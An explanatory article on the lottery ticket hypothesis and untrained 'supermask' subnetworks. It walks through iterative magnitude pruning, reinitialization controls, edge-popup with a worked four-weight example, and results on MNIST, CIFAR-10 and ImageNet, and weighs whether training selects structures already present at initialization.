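# Lottery Tickets and Supermasks: Does Training Select Subnetworks Already Present at Initialization?

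## Random starting weights, masks, and selection from a repertoire

A neural network is a function with many adjustable values, called weights. Training starts with random weights and adjusts them until the network does some task well, such as recognizing handwritten digits. Frankle and Carbin (2018), in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, proposed that the random network already contains a much smaller network, a "winning ticket", that can match the full network's accuracy when trained alone from the same starting weights. Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues (2019), in *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?*, found small networks inside random ones that perform well without any training of their weights. Both results suggest that training mostly finds things that were there at the start. Researchers disagree about whether the evidence supports this view, and part of the disagreement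 is over what "there at the start" means.

### A network before and after training

A network consists of layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies each output of the previous layer by the weight on that connection, adds up the products, and applies a fixed function to the sum. This function is usually ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Without a nonlinear function like this, many layers could compute no more than one layer could, since a weighted sum of weighted sums is another weighted sum. The first layer receives the data, such as the brightness of every pixel in an image, and the last layer gives a score to each possible answer.

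Papers in this literature often use a small network called LeNet-300-100. It takes 28 × 28 pixel images (784 inputs) and passes them through layers of 300, 100 and 10 neurons, so it has 784 × 300 + 300 × 100 + 100 × 10 = 266,200 weights.

Initialization assigns random values to those weights. A common method draws each weight from a bell curve centered on zero with standard deviation √(2/n), where n is the number of inputs to the neuron. For the first layer of LeNet-300-100, the standard deviation is about 0.05. This scale is chosen to keep signals from becoming too small or too large as they pass through the layers. The method uses no information about digits or any other task.

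Training then usually means stochastic gradient descent (SGD). It takes a small random batch of examples, measures how wrong the network's answers are (the "loss"), computes which direction of change in each weight would lower the loss, and moves each weight a small step that way. It repeats this many thousands of times. Test accuracy is the share of correct answers on examples not used in training, so a network can't score well just by memorizing its training examples.

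Most experiments on lottery tickets use one of three image collections. MNIST has 70,000 small grayscale images of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10 has 60,000 small color photographs in ten categories, such as frogs and trucks. Random guessing is right about 10% of the time on either. ImageNet is far harder, and its standard version has 1.2 million training photographs in a thousand categories. Findings on MNIST have repeatedly failed to carry over to ImageNet.

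### Masks, and how many there are

A mask is a list of zeros and ones, one for each weight. Multiplying each weight by its mask entry keeps the weights marked one and removes those marked zero. The remaining weights form a subnetwork, and the full network is called the dense network. Frankle and Carbin write θ₀ for the initial weights, m for the mask and m ⊙ θ₀ for their entry-by-entry product.

A network with four weights is enough to show what a mask can do. One input x feeds two ReLU neurons, A and B, which both feed a single output that adds up what it receives. Suppose the random starting weights are 0.5 from x to A, −1 from x to B, 2 from A to the output and 1 from B to the output, values chosen to keep the arithmetic simple. When x is positive, A passes on 0.5x, B passes on zero, and the output is 2 × 0.5x = x. When x is negative, A passes on zero, B passes on −x, and the output is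 −x. The dense network therefore computes the absolute value of x.

Now suppose the task is to return positive numbers unchanged and to return zero for negative ones. The dense network gets every negative number wrong. With the weights in the order just given, the mask (1, 0, 1, 0) keeps both of A's connections and removes both of B's. The resulting subnetwork gets every number right, even though its two remaining weights still have their random values.

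Each of the four entries can be a zero or a one, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 masks and 16 subnetworks, if the count includes the dense network and the empty one. They compute only four different functions, because a path from input to output needs both of its weights:

| Working paths | Number of masks | Output for positive x | Output for negative x |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | x | −x |
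| A only | 3 | x | 0 |
| B only | 3 | 0 | −x |
| neither | 9 | 0 | 0 |

A network with 266,200 weights has 2 to the power of 266,200 masks, a number with more than 80,000 digits. Ramanujan and colleagues take the number of subnetworks as a reason to expect that a random network contains a good one. The small example partly supports this expectation, since three of its 16 masks solve the task. But nine of them do nothing, and no mask would make this network return 3x for positive x. Even a huge number of masks may not include one that computes a given function, so it takes a proof to show how large a random network must be before it contains that function.

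Finding the right mask is a separate problem, because there are too many to try them all. *Winning the Lottery by Preserving Network Training Dynamics with Concrete Ticket Search* (2025) treats the search as combinatorial optimization. Its method replaces each yes-or-no choice about whether to keep a weight with a continuous one, so that gradients can guide the search.

### Pruning, and the belief that small networks train badly

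Pruning means deleting weights from a trained network. Researchers did this to save memory and energy long before anyone proposed the lottery ticket hypothesis. Some methods from around 1990 used second derivatives to estimate how much each deletion would increase the loss. Magnitude pruning is a cruder method that deletes the weights closest to zero, on the assumption that they contribute least.

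Han, Tran and colleagues (2015), in *Learning both Weights and Connections for Efficient Neural Networks*, trained a network, deleted every weight below a threshold, and trained the remaining weights further from the values they had reached. This reduced AlexNet, an ImageNet classifier, from 61 million weights to 6.7 million with its error rate essentially unchanged (42.78% before, 42.77% after). VGG-16, a larger classifier, went from 138 million to 10.3 million. The further training was essential. Without it, AlexNet's accuracy began to fall when a third of the connections were left, rather than about a tenth. Several rounds of deleting and retraining reduced AlexNet to a ninth of its size, compared with a fifth for a single round.

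If a network needs only a tenth of its weights, training just that tenth from the start would save computation, but the prevailing view before 2018 was that this did not work. Han and colleagues advised keeping the trained values of the remaining weights after pruning, rather than drawing new random ones for the pruned layers. They argued that the features in a network adapt to one another during training, and that gradient descent does not recover a good solution once some layers have been reinitialized. Li, Kadav and colleagues (2016), in *Pruning Filters for Efficient ConvNets*, compared the two approaches after pruning whole filters, the blocks of weights that an image network slides across a picture. A pruned version of ResNet-56, a 56-layer classifier, had an error rate of 6.94% on CIFAR-10 after retraining, while the same reduced architecture trained from new random weights had 8.69%.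 For VGG-16 the gap was much smaller, 6.60% against 6.88%. Li and colleagues suspected that networks of small capacity are hard to train.

Later experiments contradicted part of this belief. In *Rethinking the Value of Network Pruning*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2018) repeated the comparison with the same reduced ResNet-56, but trained the small network with as much computation as the large one had used. It reached 93.05% accuracy from scratch, against 92.67% for the pruned and retrained version. With no more passes through the data than the large network had, it came within 0.13 points of the retrained version. Liu and colleagues tentatively attributed the earlier results to poorly chosen training settings and unequal budgets. They found similar results for every method they tried that removes whole filters or channels.

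With weight-by-weight pruning, however, training from scratch mostly kept up on the smaller datasets but fell behind on ImageNet. *A Survey on Deep Neural Network Pruning* (2023) also found that retraining the inherited weights generally beat training from scratch, by a wide margin on ImageNet. So the old belief still holds for weight-by-weight pruning on hard tasks, and most lottery ticket experiments use this kind of pruning.

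In these tests, training "from scratch" meant giving the surviving connections new random values. Frankle and Carbin instead restored the values those connections had before the dense network was trained. On small networks this changed the outcome, and it made the original random values look more important than they had before.

### Selection and instruction

Biologists had already debated whether a good fit must be made to order or can be selected from things made in advance. The immune system produces antibodies that fit a foreign molecule (an antigen) even when chemists have only just invented that molecule. Immunologists once explained this with an instructive theory, in which the antigen served as a template that shaped the antibody. Niels Jerne proposed a selective theory in 1955, and Macfarlane Burnet recast it in terms of cells two years later. *The Quest for Antibodies and Other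 Acquired Immune Receptors* treats these proposals as the turning point. In their account, the body makes an enormous variety of antibodies beforehand, and the antigen stimulates production of the ones that happen to fit. Jerne (1984), in *The Generative Grammar of the Immune System*, put this repertoire at more than ten million different antibodies. Here and below, a repertoire is a varied stock of structures that exists before the experience that selects among them. In a 1967 essay, excerpted in Gary Cziko's *Without Miracles*, Jerne observed that biologists had repeatedly begun with instructive theories and given them up for selective ones, and he wondered whether the same would happen with the brain, writing that "perhaps learning is not learning either". Cziko cautions that selection does not mean everything was built in from birth, because the variants themselves have to come from somewhere.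 In the immune system they come from random reshuffling and mutation, and some of that mutation happens after selection has begun, while the stimulated cells multiply.

Gerald Edelman, who had won a Nobel Prize for his work on the structure of antibodies, applied the idea to the brain. In his theory of neuronal group selection, the units of selection are groups of hundreds to thousands of strongly interconnected neurons. Edelman (1993), in *Neural Darwinism*, describes two rounds of selection. In the first, during development, cells divide, migrate, connect and die in ways that genes don't fix in detail, which leaves each brain region with many variant groups, the primary repertoire. In the second, experience strengthens some synapses (the connections between neurons) and weakens others, without major changes in anatomy. The circuits favored in this way form the secondary repertoire. A third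 process, "reentry", coordinates groups in different parts of the brain through continual two-way signaling. In *The theory of neural Darwinism*, an interview recorded in 2005, Edelman compared the second round to putting a traffic cop at each point on a highway, who lets cars through fast, lets them through slowly or stops them. A mask can only remove a weight or leave it unchanged, while SGD can also adjust its value, so it isn't obvious where ordinary training belongs in Jerne's contrast.

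### Three views of what training does

The selection view is that training mostly finds and strengthens useful structures that were present at initialization. Frankle and Carbin proposed a version of it as an untested conjecture, and Bebchuk and Shavit (2026), in *Toy Combinatorial Interpretability Models Reveal Lottery Tickets in Early Feature Space*, defend a more refined version for small networks that compute logical formulas. The construction view is that training must produce weight values that initialization does not supply. Evidence for it comes from larger networks, where tickets often work better from weights that have already been trained a little. The mask-learning view is that finding a good mask can put as much task information into the network as training weights can, so the two differ less than they seem to. This view goes back to *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets* (Zhou, Lan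 and colleagues, 2019), which observed that magnitude pruning tends to zero out weights that were already moving toward zero and concluded that "masking is training".

These views emphasize three questions to different degrees, so they don't strictly conflict. One question is what the network contains before training. The four-weight network already contained a subnetwork that solved the task, and arithmetic was enough to show it.

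The existence of a good subnetwork at initialization does not show that ordinary training uses it. If the four-weight network is trained with SGD on the same task, using squared error as the loss, SGD leaves A's weights alone, since positive inputs already give the right answer, and shrinks B's toward zero, which looks like selection. If the task changes so that positive x should give 3x, SGD must also raise the product of A's two weights from 1 to 3, a value no mask could have produced. Training then both selects a path and builds its strength. In a network with millions of weights, it is harder to tell how much of training is selection and how much is construction, and a good subnetwork could be present from the first step without SGD ever using it.

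The task information enters through the choice of mask, since the random weights contained none. Picking (1, 0, 1, 0) out of the 16 masks required knowing the right answers, or at least checking the candidates against them. Likewise, when an algorithm searches for a mask on LeNet-300-100 and leaves every surviving weight at its random value, it makes 266,200 yes-or-no choices using the labeled images that SGD would have used to train the weights.

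## Winning tickets in small networks as evidence for selection

Frankle and Carbin made their masks by first training the dense network and seeing which weights ended up large. Their hypothesis requires that the subnetwork, trained alone from its original random weights, reach at least the dense network's test accuracy in no more training steps than the dense network took.

In symbols, let θ₀ be the starting weights and |θ| the number of them. Train the dense network with SGD, and let j be the step at which its loss on held-out examples is lowest and a its test accuracy at that step. Now pick a mask m, start again from m ⊙ θ₀, and train on the same data while the removed weights stay at zero. This time the held-out loss is lowest at step j′, with test accuracy a′. According to the hypothesis, there is a mask m for which

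j′ ≤ j, a′ ≥ a and ‖m‖₀ ≪ |θ|,

where ‖m‖₀ is the number of ones in the mask and ≪ means "far smaller than". Step j is the early-stopping point. Held-out loss usually falls and then rises again, as the network begins to fit quirks of its training examples, so its lowest point is a sensible place to stop. How soon a network gets there serves as the measure of how fast it learns.

The condition on speed excludes small networks that catch up only after much longer training, and Liu and colleagues showed that such networks exist. The condition on size prevents every dense network from counting as its own ticket. The hypothesis gives no method for finding m.

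### Iterative magnitude pruning, step by step

Frankle and Carbin's method for finding a ticket is iterative magnitude pruning (IMP). For LeNet-300-100 on MNIST it goes like this:

1. Draw random starting weights θ₀ and keep a copy.
2. Train the network for 50,000 steps.
3. In each layer, remove the 20% of the remaining weights that are closest to zero (10% in the small output layer).
4. Reset every surviving weight to its value in θ₀.
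5. Go back to step 2, and stop when the network is small enough.

One-shot pruning goes through steps 2 to 4 once, removing all the unwanted weights at the same time. It takes one training run to get down to about 5% of the weights, while iterative pruning takes 14 runs at 20% a round or 28 runs at 10% a round. But one-shot pruning finds larger tickets. In an early version of the MNIST experiment, one-shot tickets fell to the dense network's performance with 10% to 15% of the weights left, while iterative tickets kept the dense network's accuracy until only 3.6% of the weights were left.

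The reset in step 4 distinguishes IMP from the older procedure of Han and colleagues, who continued training from the values the weights had reached. Frankle and Carbin also tried choosing the mask the older way and resetting the weights only at the end. The resulting tickets performed nearly as well except at very small sizes.

Each round keeps 80% of the remaining weights, so a fraction 0.8^i is left after i rounds. *One Loop, Two Gains* (2026), which combines IMP with a method for choosing which examples to label, gives the general formula for the share removed after i rounds as 1 − (1 − p)^i, where p is the share removed in each round. The output layer is pruned more slowly, so slightly more weights remain in total. LeNet-300-100 has 265,200 weights in its first two layers and 1,000 in its last, so seven rounds leave 265,200 × 0.8⁷ + 1,000 × 0.9⁷ ≈ 56,100 weights, or 21.1%.

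| Rounds | Weights left | Share left | Compared with the dense network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 136,500 | 51.3% | learns faster, with higher accuracy |
| 7 | 56,100 | 21.1% | reaches early stopping 38% sooner |
| 9 | 36,000 | 13.5% | has its largest gain in accuracy, about 0.3 points |
| 15 | 9,500 | 3.6% | about the same speed and accuracy |

Removing weights improved this network up to a point. Frankle and Carbin used Adam, a relative of SGD that adapts the step size for each weight. They found the same general pattern with plain SGD and across a range of learning rates. With some SGD settings, the tickets still performed well below 1% of the original size.

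### The same mask with new random weights

A ticket differs from an ordinary small network in its pattern of connections and its starting values. The pattern alone might explain why it trains well. MNIST digits sit in the middle of the image, so a mask that cuts connections from the edge pixels could help whatever values the remaining weights had. Liu and colleagues had found that when whole filters were removed, only the resulting architecture mattered. If that were also true here, the tickets would be evidence about wiring, and there would be little reason to think the random starting values contained anything useful.

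Frankle and Carbin therefore kept each ticket's mask and drew new random values for its weights from the same distribution. With 21% of the weights left, the ticket with its original values reached early stopping 2.51 times as fast as the reinitialized ticket and was half a percentage point more accurate. That is a fair amount on MNIST, where such networks already get all but a few percent of the digits right. As pruning went on, the reinitialized tickets learned more and more slowly, while the original tickets at first learned faster.

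The argument for selection depends on this control, because the two networks differ only in their starting values. *Explaining Machine Learning and Memorization with Statistical Mechanics* (2026), which sets up a simple model of lottery tickets, notes that a large network may well contain subnetworks that can fit the data, but that it isn't obvious that any of them has lucky starting conditions that make it easier to train than one with fresh random weights.

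The reverse control kept the original values and shuffled the positions of the connections within each layer. Those networks did slightly worse still. Frankle and Carbin concluded that a ticket needs both its structure and its values, and that structure may matter more. They also added random noise to the starting values. Noise half as large as the original spread of the weights barely lowered accuracy, and with noise three times that spread the tickets still beat the versions with new values. A ticket therefore doesn't depend on its exact starting values, and later work investigated whether the signs of the weights were what mattered.

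On CIFAR-10, Frankle and Carbin used three networks called Conv-2, Conv-4 and Conv-6, which have two, four and six convolutional layers (layers made of filters) followed by ordinary layers. The gains were larger than on MNIST. These are their results on held-out images:

| Network | Dense accuracy | Ticket accuracy (weights left) | Speed-up to early stopping (weights left) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conv-2 | 67.6% | 70.9% (3%) | 4.8 times (8.8%) |
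| Conv-4 | 74.9% | 78.6% (5.4%) | 4.27 times (11.1%) |
| Conv-6 | 79.1% | 81.5% (9.3%) | 2.61 times (11.9%) |

Pruning improved Conv-4 even when the network was trained with dropout, raising accuracy from 77.6% for the dense network to 82.6% for a ticket with 7.6% of its weights. Dropout switches off a random selection of neurons at every training step and is a standard way to reduce memorization of training examples. If pruning helped only because a smaller network has less room to memorize, it should have added little once dropout was in use.

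The control with new random weights gave a less clear result on these networks. The reinitialized versions again learned more slowly as pruning continued, but at moderate levels of pruning the accuracy of Conv-2 and Conv-4 held steady or even rose, so their structure alone had some value. The original values mattered most under heavy pruning. In an early version of the experiment, Conv-2 matched the dense network's accuracy with as little as about 5.5% of its weights when they were reinitialized, and with as little as 1.2% when they kept their original values. For Conv-4 the figures were 22.7% and 1.9%.

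### From a tested hypothesis to an untested conjecture

These experiments test whether a subnetwork trains well on its own. Frankle and Carbin also proposed, in what they labeled an untested conjecture, that SGD "seeks out and trains" a well-initialized subset of the dense network's weights. If so, dense networks would be easier to train than small ones because they contain more subnetworks from which training might recover a winning ticket. In *Smarter training of neural networks*, Carbin told MIT News that a large network is like "a big bag of tickets", only a few of which win.

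Later writers have often merged the conjecture with the hypothesis. *Implicit Regularization and Generalization in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2026) presents the full network as a "search space" in which gradient-based training identifies the good subnetworks, as if the pruning experiments had established this. *Updating the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, a post on the Alignment Forum, reports the boldest version, which it credits to Daniel Kokotajlo. In this version, some subnetwork is already decent at the task before training, and training reinforces it while damping the others so they don't interfere.

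The case for selection is stronger than these slogans suggest. Pruning shows that a small network can represent what the dense one has learned, so the dense network's advantage must lie in training. The control with new random weights shows that a small network with the right wiring can still train badly if its starting weights are wrong. A natural explanation is that small networks fail because they get only one draw of starting weights, while a large network gets many draws at once, in overlapping subnetworks, and one of them is likely to be good. Jerne similarly argued that the body already makes many different antibodies and that an antigen selects the ones that fit it.

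The argument from size works as described in at least one problem. *Tilting the Odds at the Lottery* (Sarao Mannelli, Ivashynka and colleagues, 2024) studies a network with one hidden layer that must classify points from four clusters. Two clusters on opposite sides of the center belong to one class, and two more, at right angles to them, belong to the other. All four lie in a single plane, and the many other input dimensions are irrelevant. An optimal solution needs at least four neurons, because each cluster needs a neuron aligned with it. Earlier mathematical work had shown that when the clusters are very tight, the outcome depends on how the neurons are initialized. If the network has only four neurons and two of them start out leaning toward the same cluster, another cluster is left without a neuron, and training never corrects this.

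If each neuron is equally likely to move toward any of the four clusters, four neurons cover all of them with probability 4!/4⁴, or about 9%. The probability rises to about 78% with ten neurons and nearly 99% with twenty. Frankle and Carbin saw something similar in an early experiment on XOR, the simplest task with this crosswise arrangement of classes. Winning tickets taken from larger networks learned XOR far more often than small networks with their own random weights did.

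In this model, the starting weights determine which neuron is selected for which cluster, but training creates nearly all of the detector. A random neuron with d inputs has, on average, only 2/d of the squared length of its weight vector in the plane that contains the clusters, which is 0.2% when d is 1,000. Training has to turn this slight initial alignment into a neuron that responds only to its cluster.

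*Luck Matters* (2019) reached a similar conclusion by studying a "student" network that learns to imitate a "teacher" network. Student neurons that initially overlap more with a teacher neuron converge to it faster, and on this account a winning ticket keeps those neurons. In the paper's illustration, a teacher with two filters trains a student with four, and two of the student's filters end up matching the teacher's. If those two are reset to their initial weights and the other two are held at zero, retraining brings the same two filters to the same targets.

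### What the argument from size leaves unproved

Frankle and Carbin tested one consequence of the argument by pruning versions of LeNet with larger and smaller layers. If bigger networks hold better tickets, a ticket of a given size should do better when it comes from a bigger network. Tickets from larger networks did reach higher accuracy, and Frankle and Carbin gave two possible explanations. Gradient descent may have found a better ticket because there were more to choose from, or the larger networks may have benefited from having more neurons, since even after pruning to the same number of weights they can form sparse structures that don't fit in a smaller network. The second explanation doesn't depend on lucky starting values. Tickets from larger networks learned only marginally faster, and whatever the original size, tickets returned to the dense network's accuracy at roughly 9,000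 to 15,000 weights.

A commenter on *Updating the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* pointed out that the original paper doesn't show that SGD finds a ticket, because a subnetwork trained alone may not end up with the weights it would have had inside the dense network. The objection seems right, since the gradients for the ticket's weights in the dense run also depend on the weights IMP later deletes. Training the ticket alone removes that influence, and the ticket's good performance can't show how large the influence was.

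The most serious difficulty is that the mask comes from a finished training run. By the time IMP has reduced LeNet to 21% of its weights, it has trained the network seven times on the labeled digits. Someone who believes that training builds features from scratch could therefore explain the main results without a lucky subnetwork. Suppose SGD, starting from θ₀, builds useful features in certain places, and the weights there end up large, so the mask keeps them. Retraining from the same θ₀ would then tend to build features in the same places, where the connections remain. Retraining from new random values would tend to build them elsewhere, where the mask has already cut the connections. The control would come out just as it did, because the mask was fitted only to the original values.

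This doesn't refute selection, because if θ₀ determines where features form, the starting weights do influence which parts of the network win. But it does mean that the control can't establish how much of a feature was there before training, and two other results from Frankle and Carbin suggest that it was not much. The first is that the ticket's weights moved further during training than the weights outside it, and mostly away from zero. If the ticket were already close to a solution, its weights should have needed little adjustment. At the start, a ticket has the capacity to train well, which is a weaker property than being able to classify digits.

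Second, a weight's initial size is not enough to pick a winning ticket. Nearly all the weights that started near zero stayed small, and pruning removed them in the first few rounds, so the survivors came from the two extremes of the starting distribution. However, when Frankle and Carbin tried pruning the smallest weights before any training, it failed. Large starting values are common among winners, but it took a training run to tell which of them mattered.

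Carbin described the remaining problem as identifying the winning tickets "without seeing the winning numbers first". Progress was slow for several years. Frankle found in his 2023 thesis that the methods then available for pruning at initialization extracted nothing useful except how many weights to keep in each layer, and that simple magnitude pruning matched the best of them. *Winning the Lottery by Preserving Network Training Dynamics with Concrete Ticket Search* has since found tickets near initialization that equal or beat those from IMP with weights reset to an early training step. Repeated training is therefore no longer the only way to find a good ticket, but the new method still needs a gradient-guided search to find the mask and doesn't get it directly from the starting weights.

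All of this evidence comes from small networks. *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2019) found that tickets in larger networks usually reach full accuracy only when they start from weights that have already had some training.

### Bayesian networks and other extensions

Other methods can now produce small trained networks with less computation than IMP. *Finding Sparse Subnetworks in One Training Cycle via Progressive Magnitude-Based Pruning* (2026) reports better accuracy from removing weights gradually during a single training run, which suggests that compression doesn't require repeated training. This result has less bearing on selection, because a single run never resets the remaining weights to their starting values to test whether those values were enough.

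*Bayesian Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Kuhn, Weyrauch and colleagues, 2026) is a more informative extension. A Bayesian neural network stores a bell curve for each weight, with a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, instead of a single number. It draws several sets of weights from these curves and averages their predictions, which gives a measure of uncertainty. Sparse versions would be useful in practice because training a Bayesian network took roughly three to six times as long as training an ordinary one in these experiments. The extension is also of theoretical interest because it isn't obvious that a ticket can depend on particular starting values when each weight is a distribution.

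Kuhn and colleagues pruned two convolutional networks, ResNet-18 and VGG11, and a small vision transformer, ViT-tiny, all on CIFAR-10. They ran 20 rounds, each removing 20% of the remaining weights, which left about 1.2%. They compared several rules for choosing which weights to remove. Ranking by |μ|, the Bayesian counterpart of magnitude, worked well, as did ranking by |μ|/σ, which also penalizes uncertain weights. With up to 90% of the weights removed, the Bayesian tickets matched their dense networks in almost all cases. However, the initial standard deviations were only 1% of the usual scale for random weights, so each weight began very close to a definite number.

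In Kuhn and colleagues' control experiments on ResNet-18 and VGG11, tickets with new random weights performed almost as well as the original tickets. So did networks whose masks had been shuffled within each layer, which preserves only the number of weights each layer keeps. Spreading the same number of weights evenly over the layers, or scattering them at random through the whole network, removed the advantage. These results held for both the ordinary and Bayesian versions of the two networks. Most of a ticket's benefit in these networks came from a good allocation of weights among layers, which doesn't depend on a lucky initialization.

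That explanation can't account for the original MNIST result. Frankle and Carbin pruned LeNet at a fixed rate in each layer, so every network pruned on that schedule, including the ticket and its reinitialized copy, had the same allocation by design. ViT-tiny also behaved more like LeNet. Only the combination of the mask and the original weights performed well, and the other versions all lost accuracy together as pruning increased. Kuhn and colleagues suspect that convolutional networks are already suited to images by design, while a transformer has to learn everything that suits it to images and so depends more on its initial weights.

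They also found tickets in ordinary networks and transplanted them into Bayesian ones for a final round of training, which cut the computation by up to half. The transplanted tickets matched the others in ResNet-18 and VGG11. In ViT-tiny, where the original weights had mattered most, they were less accurate than they had been in the ordinary network.

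## Untrained subnetworks that classify well

Zhou and colleagues tested winning tickets before training them and found that one could already classify nearly 40% of MNIST digits correctly. The untrained network it came from got about 10% right with no mask or with a random mask. They used the term "supermask" for a mask that raises an untrained network's accuracy well above chance. Later authors often call the resulting subnetworks "strong" lottery tickets.

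### Masks taken from a trained network

These first supermasks came from ordinary magnitude pruning, which tends to remove weights that training was already shrinking. Applying the mask therefore crudely reproduces part of the effect of training, even though the surviving weights return to their initial values.

Magnitude pruning can keep the wrong weights when training changes their sign. If a weight starts at −0.05 and ends at 0.2, the mask keeps it because 0.2 is large, but the reset returns it to −0.05, where its effect on the neuron is the opposite of the one it had after training. Zhou and colleagues tried keeping only weights that ended up large and still had their original sign. Accuracy without training rose to about 80% on MNIST and 24% on CIFAR-10. They then replaced every surviving weight with a constant of the same sign, equal in size to the standard deviation of its layer's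 starting weights. This "signed constant" version reached 86% on MNIST and 41% on CIFAR-10, so the varied sizes of the random weights had been lowering accuracy.

Like the masks of winning tickets, these masks still depended on a finished training run. The next step was to keep the weights at their initial values and train only the mask.

### Learning the mask directly

Zhou and colleagues gave each weight an adjustable number, which they converted into a probability between 0 and 1. At every step, the algorithm included each weight with that probability, and SGD adjusted the numbers to lower the loss. This took learning rates of 20 to 100, far above normal values. They also rescaled the weights as the mask changed. For example, if the mask kept half of a layer's weights, they doubled those weights so that the signal passing through the layer didn't fade.

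The table gives test accuracy for the best masks of each kind, all applied to signed constants:

| Network | Mask from a trained network | Learned mask | Learned mask with rescaling | Trained weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-300-100 (MNIST) | 86.3% | 96.4% | 98.0% | 97.7% |
| Conv-2 (CIFAR-10) | 37.4% | 66.3% | 66.0% | 69.2% |
| Conv-4 (CIFAR-10) | 39.7% | 66.2% | 72.5% | 75.4% |
| Conv-6 (CIFAR-10) | 41.0% | 65.4% | 76.5% | 78.3% |

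On MNIST, the best untrained subnetwork did slightly better than the trained network, and on CIFAR-10 it came within about two or three points. Rescaling added 11 points for Conv-6 and nothing for Conv-2, probably because the signal fades more with each layer. Rescaling multiplies all the surviving weights in a layer by the same number, so it can't adjust weights individually, but it does slightly more than delete weights.

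### Edge-popup, step by step

Ramanujan and colleagues suspected that the random sampling was holding this method back. In a large network, the algorithm will almost never see the same subnetwork twice, which makes its gradients unstable. Their alternative, edge-popup, has no sampling. ("Edge" is another word for a connection.) It works as follows:

1. Draw random weights and freeze them. Give every connection a score, which also starts at a random value.
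2. In each layer, keep the k% of connections with the highest scores, and compute the network's output using only those.
3. Work out how the loss would change if the input to each neuron changed.
4. Update the score of every connection, including the ones left out in step 2.
5. Go back to step 2 with a new batch of examples.

For a connection from neuron u to neuron v, the update in step 4 is

s ← s − α × (∂L/∂I) × Z × w,

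where s is the score, α the learning rate, L the loss, I the total input to v, Z the output of u and w the frozen weight. The product Z × w is what the connection would add to v's input. If that addition would lower the loss, the score rises.

This gradient is an approximation. A tiny change in a connection's score normally doesn't change whether the connection is in the top k%, so the output stays the same and the true gradient is zero. Edge-popup instead uses a "straight-through" estimate, which ignores the threshold when computing gradients. This lets a deleted connection gain score until it returns to the subnetwork.

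The task for the earlier four-weight network is to return positive numbers unchanged and zero for negative ones. Neuron A has an incoming weight of 0.5 and an outgoing weight of 2, and neuron B's are −1 and 1. With k at 50%, each layer keeps one of its two connections. Suppose the first layer currently keeps the connection from x to A, while the second keeps the one from B to the output, because its score is 0.5 and the connection from A to the output scores only 0.3. No path then connects x to the output, so the output is always zero.

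Now the algorithm sees x = 2, for which the right answer is 2. With a loss of ½(output − 2)², the loss is 2 and its derivative with respect to the output is −2. Neuron A puts out 0.5 × 2 = 1 and neuron B puts out 0. With a learning rate of 0.1, the new scores in the second layer are:

- A to the output: 0.3 − 0.1 × (−2) × 1 × 2 = 0.7
- B to the output: 0.5 − 0.1 × (−2) × 0 × 1 = 0.5

A's connection now has the higher score and replaces B's. The output becomes 2 × 1 = 2, and the loss falls to zero. None of the four weights has changed.

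Ramanujan and colleagues proved that a swap like this lowers the loss on the current batch if the loss is smooth enough and the swap changes the neuron's input only slightly. The connection that enters must have gained more score than the one it replaces, and a connection gains score in proportion to how much its contribution would reduce the loss. The proof doesn't guarantee that the loss falls on other examples or that the search finds the best mask.

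### Results on ImageNet

Edge-popup was the first method to find good supermasks on ImageNet. Ramanujan and colleagues kept 30% of the weights in three large random networks and tried two kinds of random weights, bell-curve ("normal") values and signed constants:

| Random network | Weights kept | Accuracy, normal weights | Accuracy, signed constants | Same network, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
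| ResNet-50 | 7.6 million | 61.71% | 68.6% | 76.1% |
| ResNet-101 | 13 million | 66.15% | 72.3% | not given |
| Wide ResNet-50 | 20.6 million | 67.95% | 73.3% | 78.1% |

The best-known of these results is the 73.3% in the last row. A trained ResNet-34 has the same accuracy with 21.8 million weights, so the untrained subnetwork matches a trained network of about its own size. But edge-popup selected that subnetwork from 69 million random weights, and training all of them gives 78.1%. Ramanujan and colleagues attribute the gap to the difficulty of ImageNet. Networks of a practical size have much less spare capacity on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10.

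### Width, the share of weights kept, and the random distribution

If edge-popup succeeds because a large random network contains many candidates, wider networks should give better results. When Ramanujan and colleagues widened Conv-4 and Conv-6, the accuracy gap between the untrained subnetwork and the trained dense network shrank, and for a wide enough Conv-6 it disappeared. The wider subnetworks also had more weights, which could have explained the improvement, so the researchers widened Conv-4 again while lowering k to keep the number of surviving weights constant. Accuracy still rose. This supports the idea that more candidates help, but, as in Frankle and Carbin's experiment with larger versions of LeNet, the improvement could also come from spreading the weights over more neurons.

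Accuracy also depended on k, the percentage of weights kept. On CIFAR-10, it was highest when k was between 30% and 70% and lowest near 0% and 100%. With k near 100%, the subnetwork is almost the same as the random dense network, and with k near zero, it has too few weights left. Ramanujan and colleagues also pointed out that the number of possible masks is largest at 50%. A layer of ten weights has 252 masks that keep five weights but only ten that keep nine. The number of masks can't be the whole explanation, though, because later methods found masks that work about as well with a tenth of the weights or fewer.

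The distribution of the random weights had a surprisingly large effect. On the random Wide ResNet-50, signed constants beat normal weights by more than five points. One plausible reason is that 38% of the values drawn from a normal distribution lie within half a standard deviation of zero, and a connection that weak contributes little even if the mask keeps it. The overall scale of the weights also matters, because a mask can't correct weights that are too small, as ordinary training can. When a mask removes 70% of the weights, the signals passing through the network shrink, so Ramanujan and colleagues compensated by making all the initial weights √(1/0.3) ≈ 1.8 times as large. This made no visible difference on CIFAR-10 but helped considerably on ImageNet.

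### One random network for many tasks

A network trained on one task and then on another usually gets much worse at the first, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. In *Supermasks in Superposition*, Wortsman, Ramanujan and colleagues (2020) prevented this by keeping the weights of a single random network fixed and learning a separate mask for each of many tasks.

One experiment divided ImageNet into 100 tasks of ten categories each. Masks applied to one random ResNet-50 averaged 89.58% accuracy, compared with 92.55% for 100 separately trained networks. The masks took up 195 megabytes, while the trained networks took up more than 10,000. Sparser masks averaged 86.37% and took up 65.5 megabytes, less than a single trained ResNet-50. The random weights take almost no storage, since a computer can regenerate them from a random seed.

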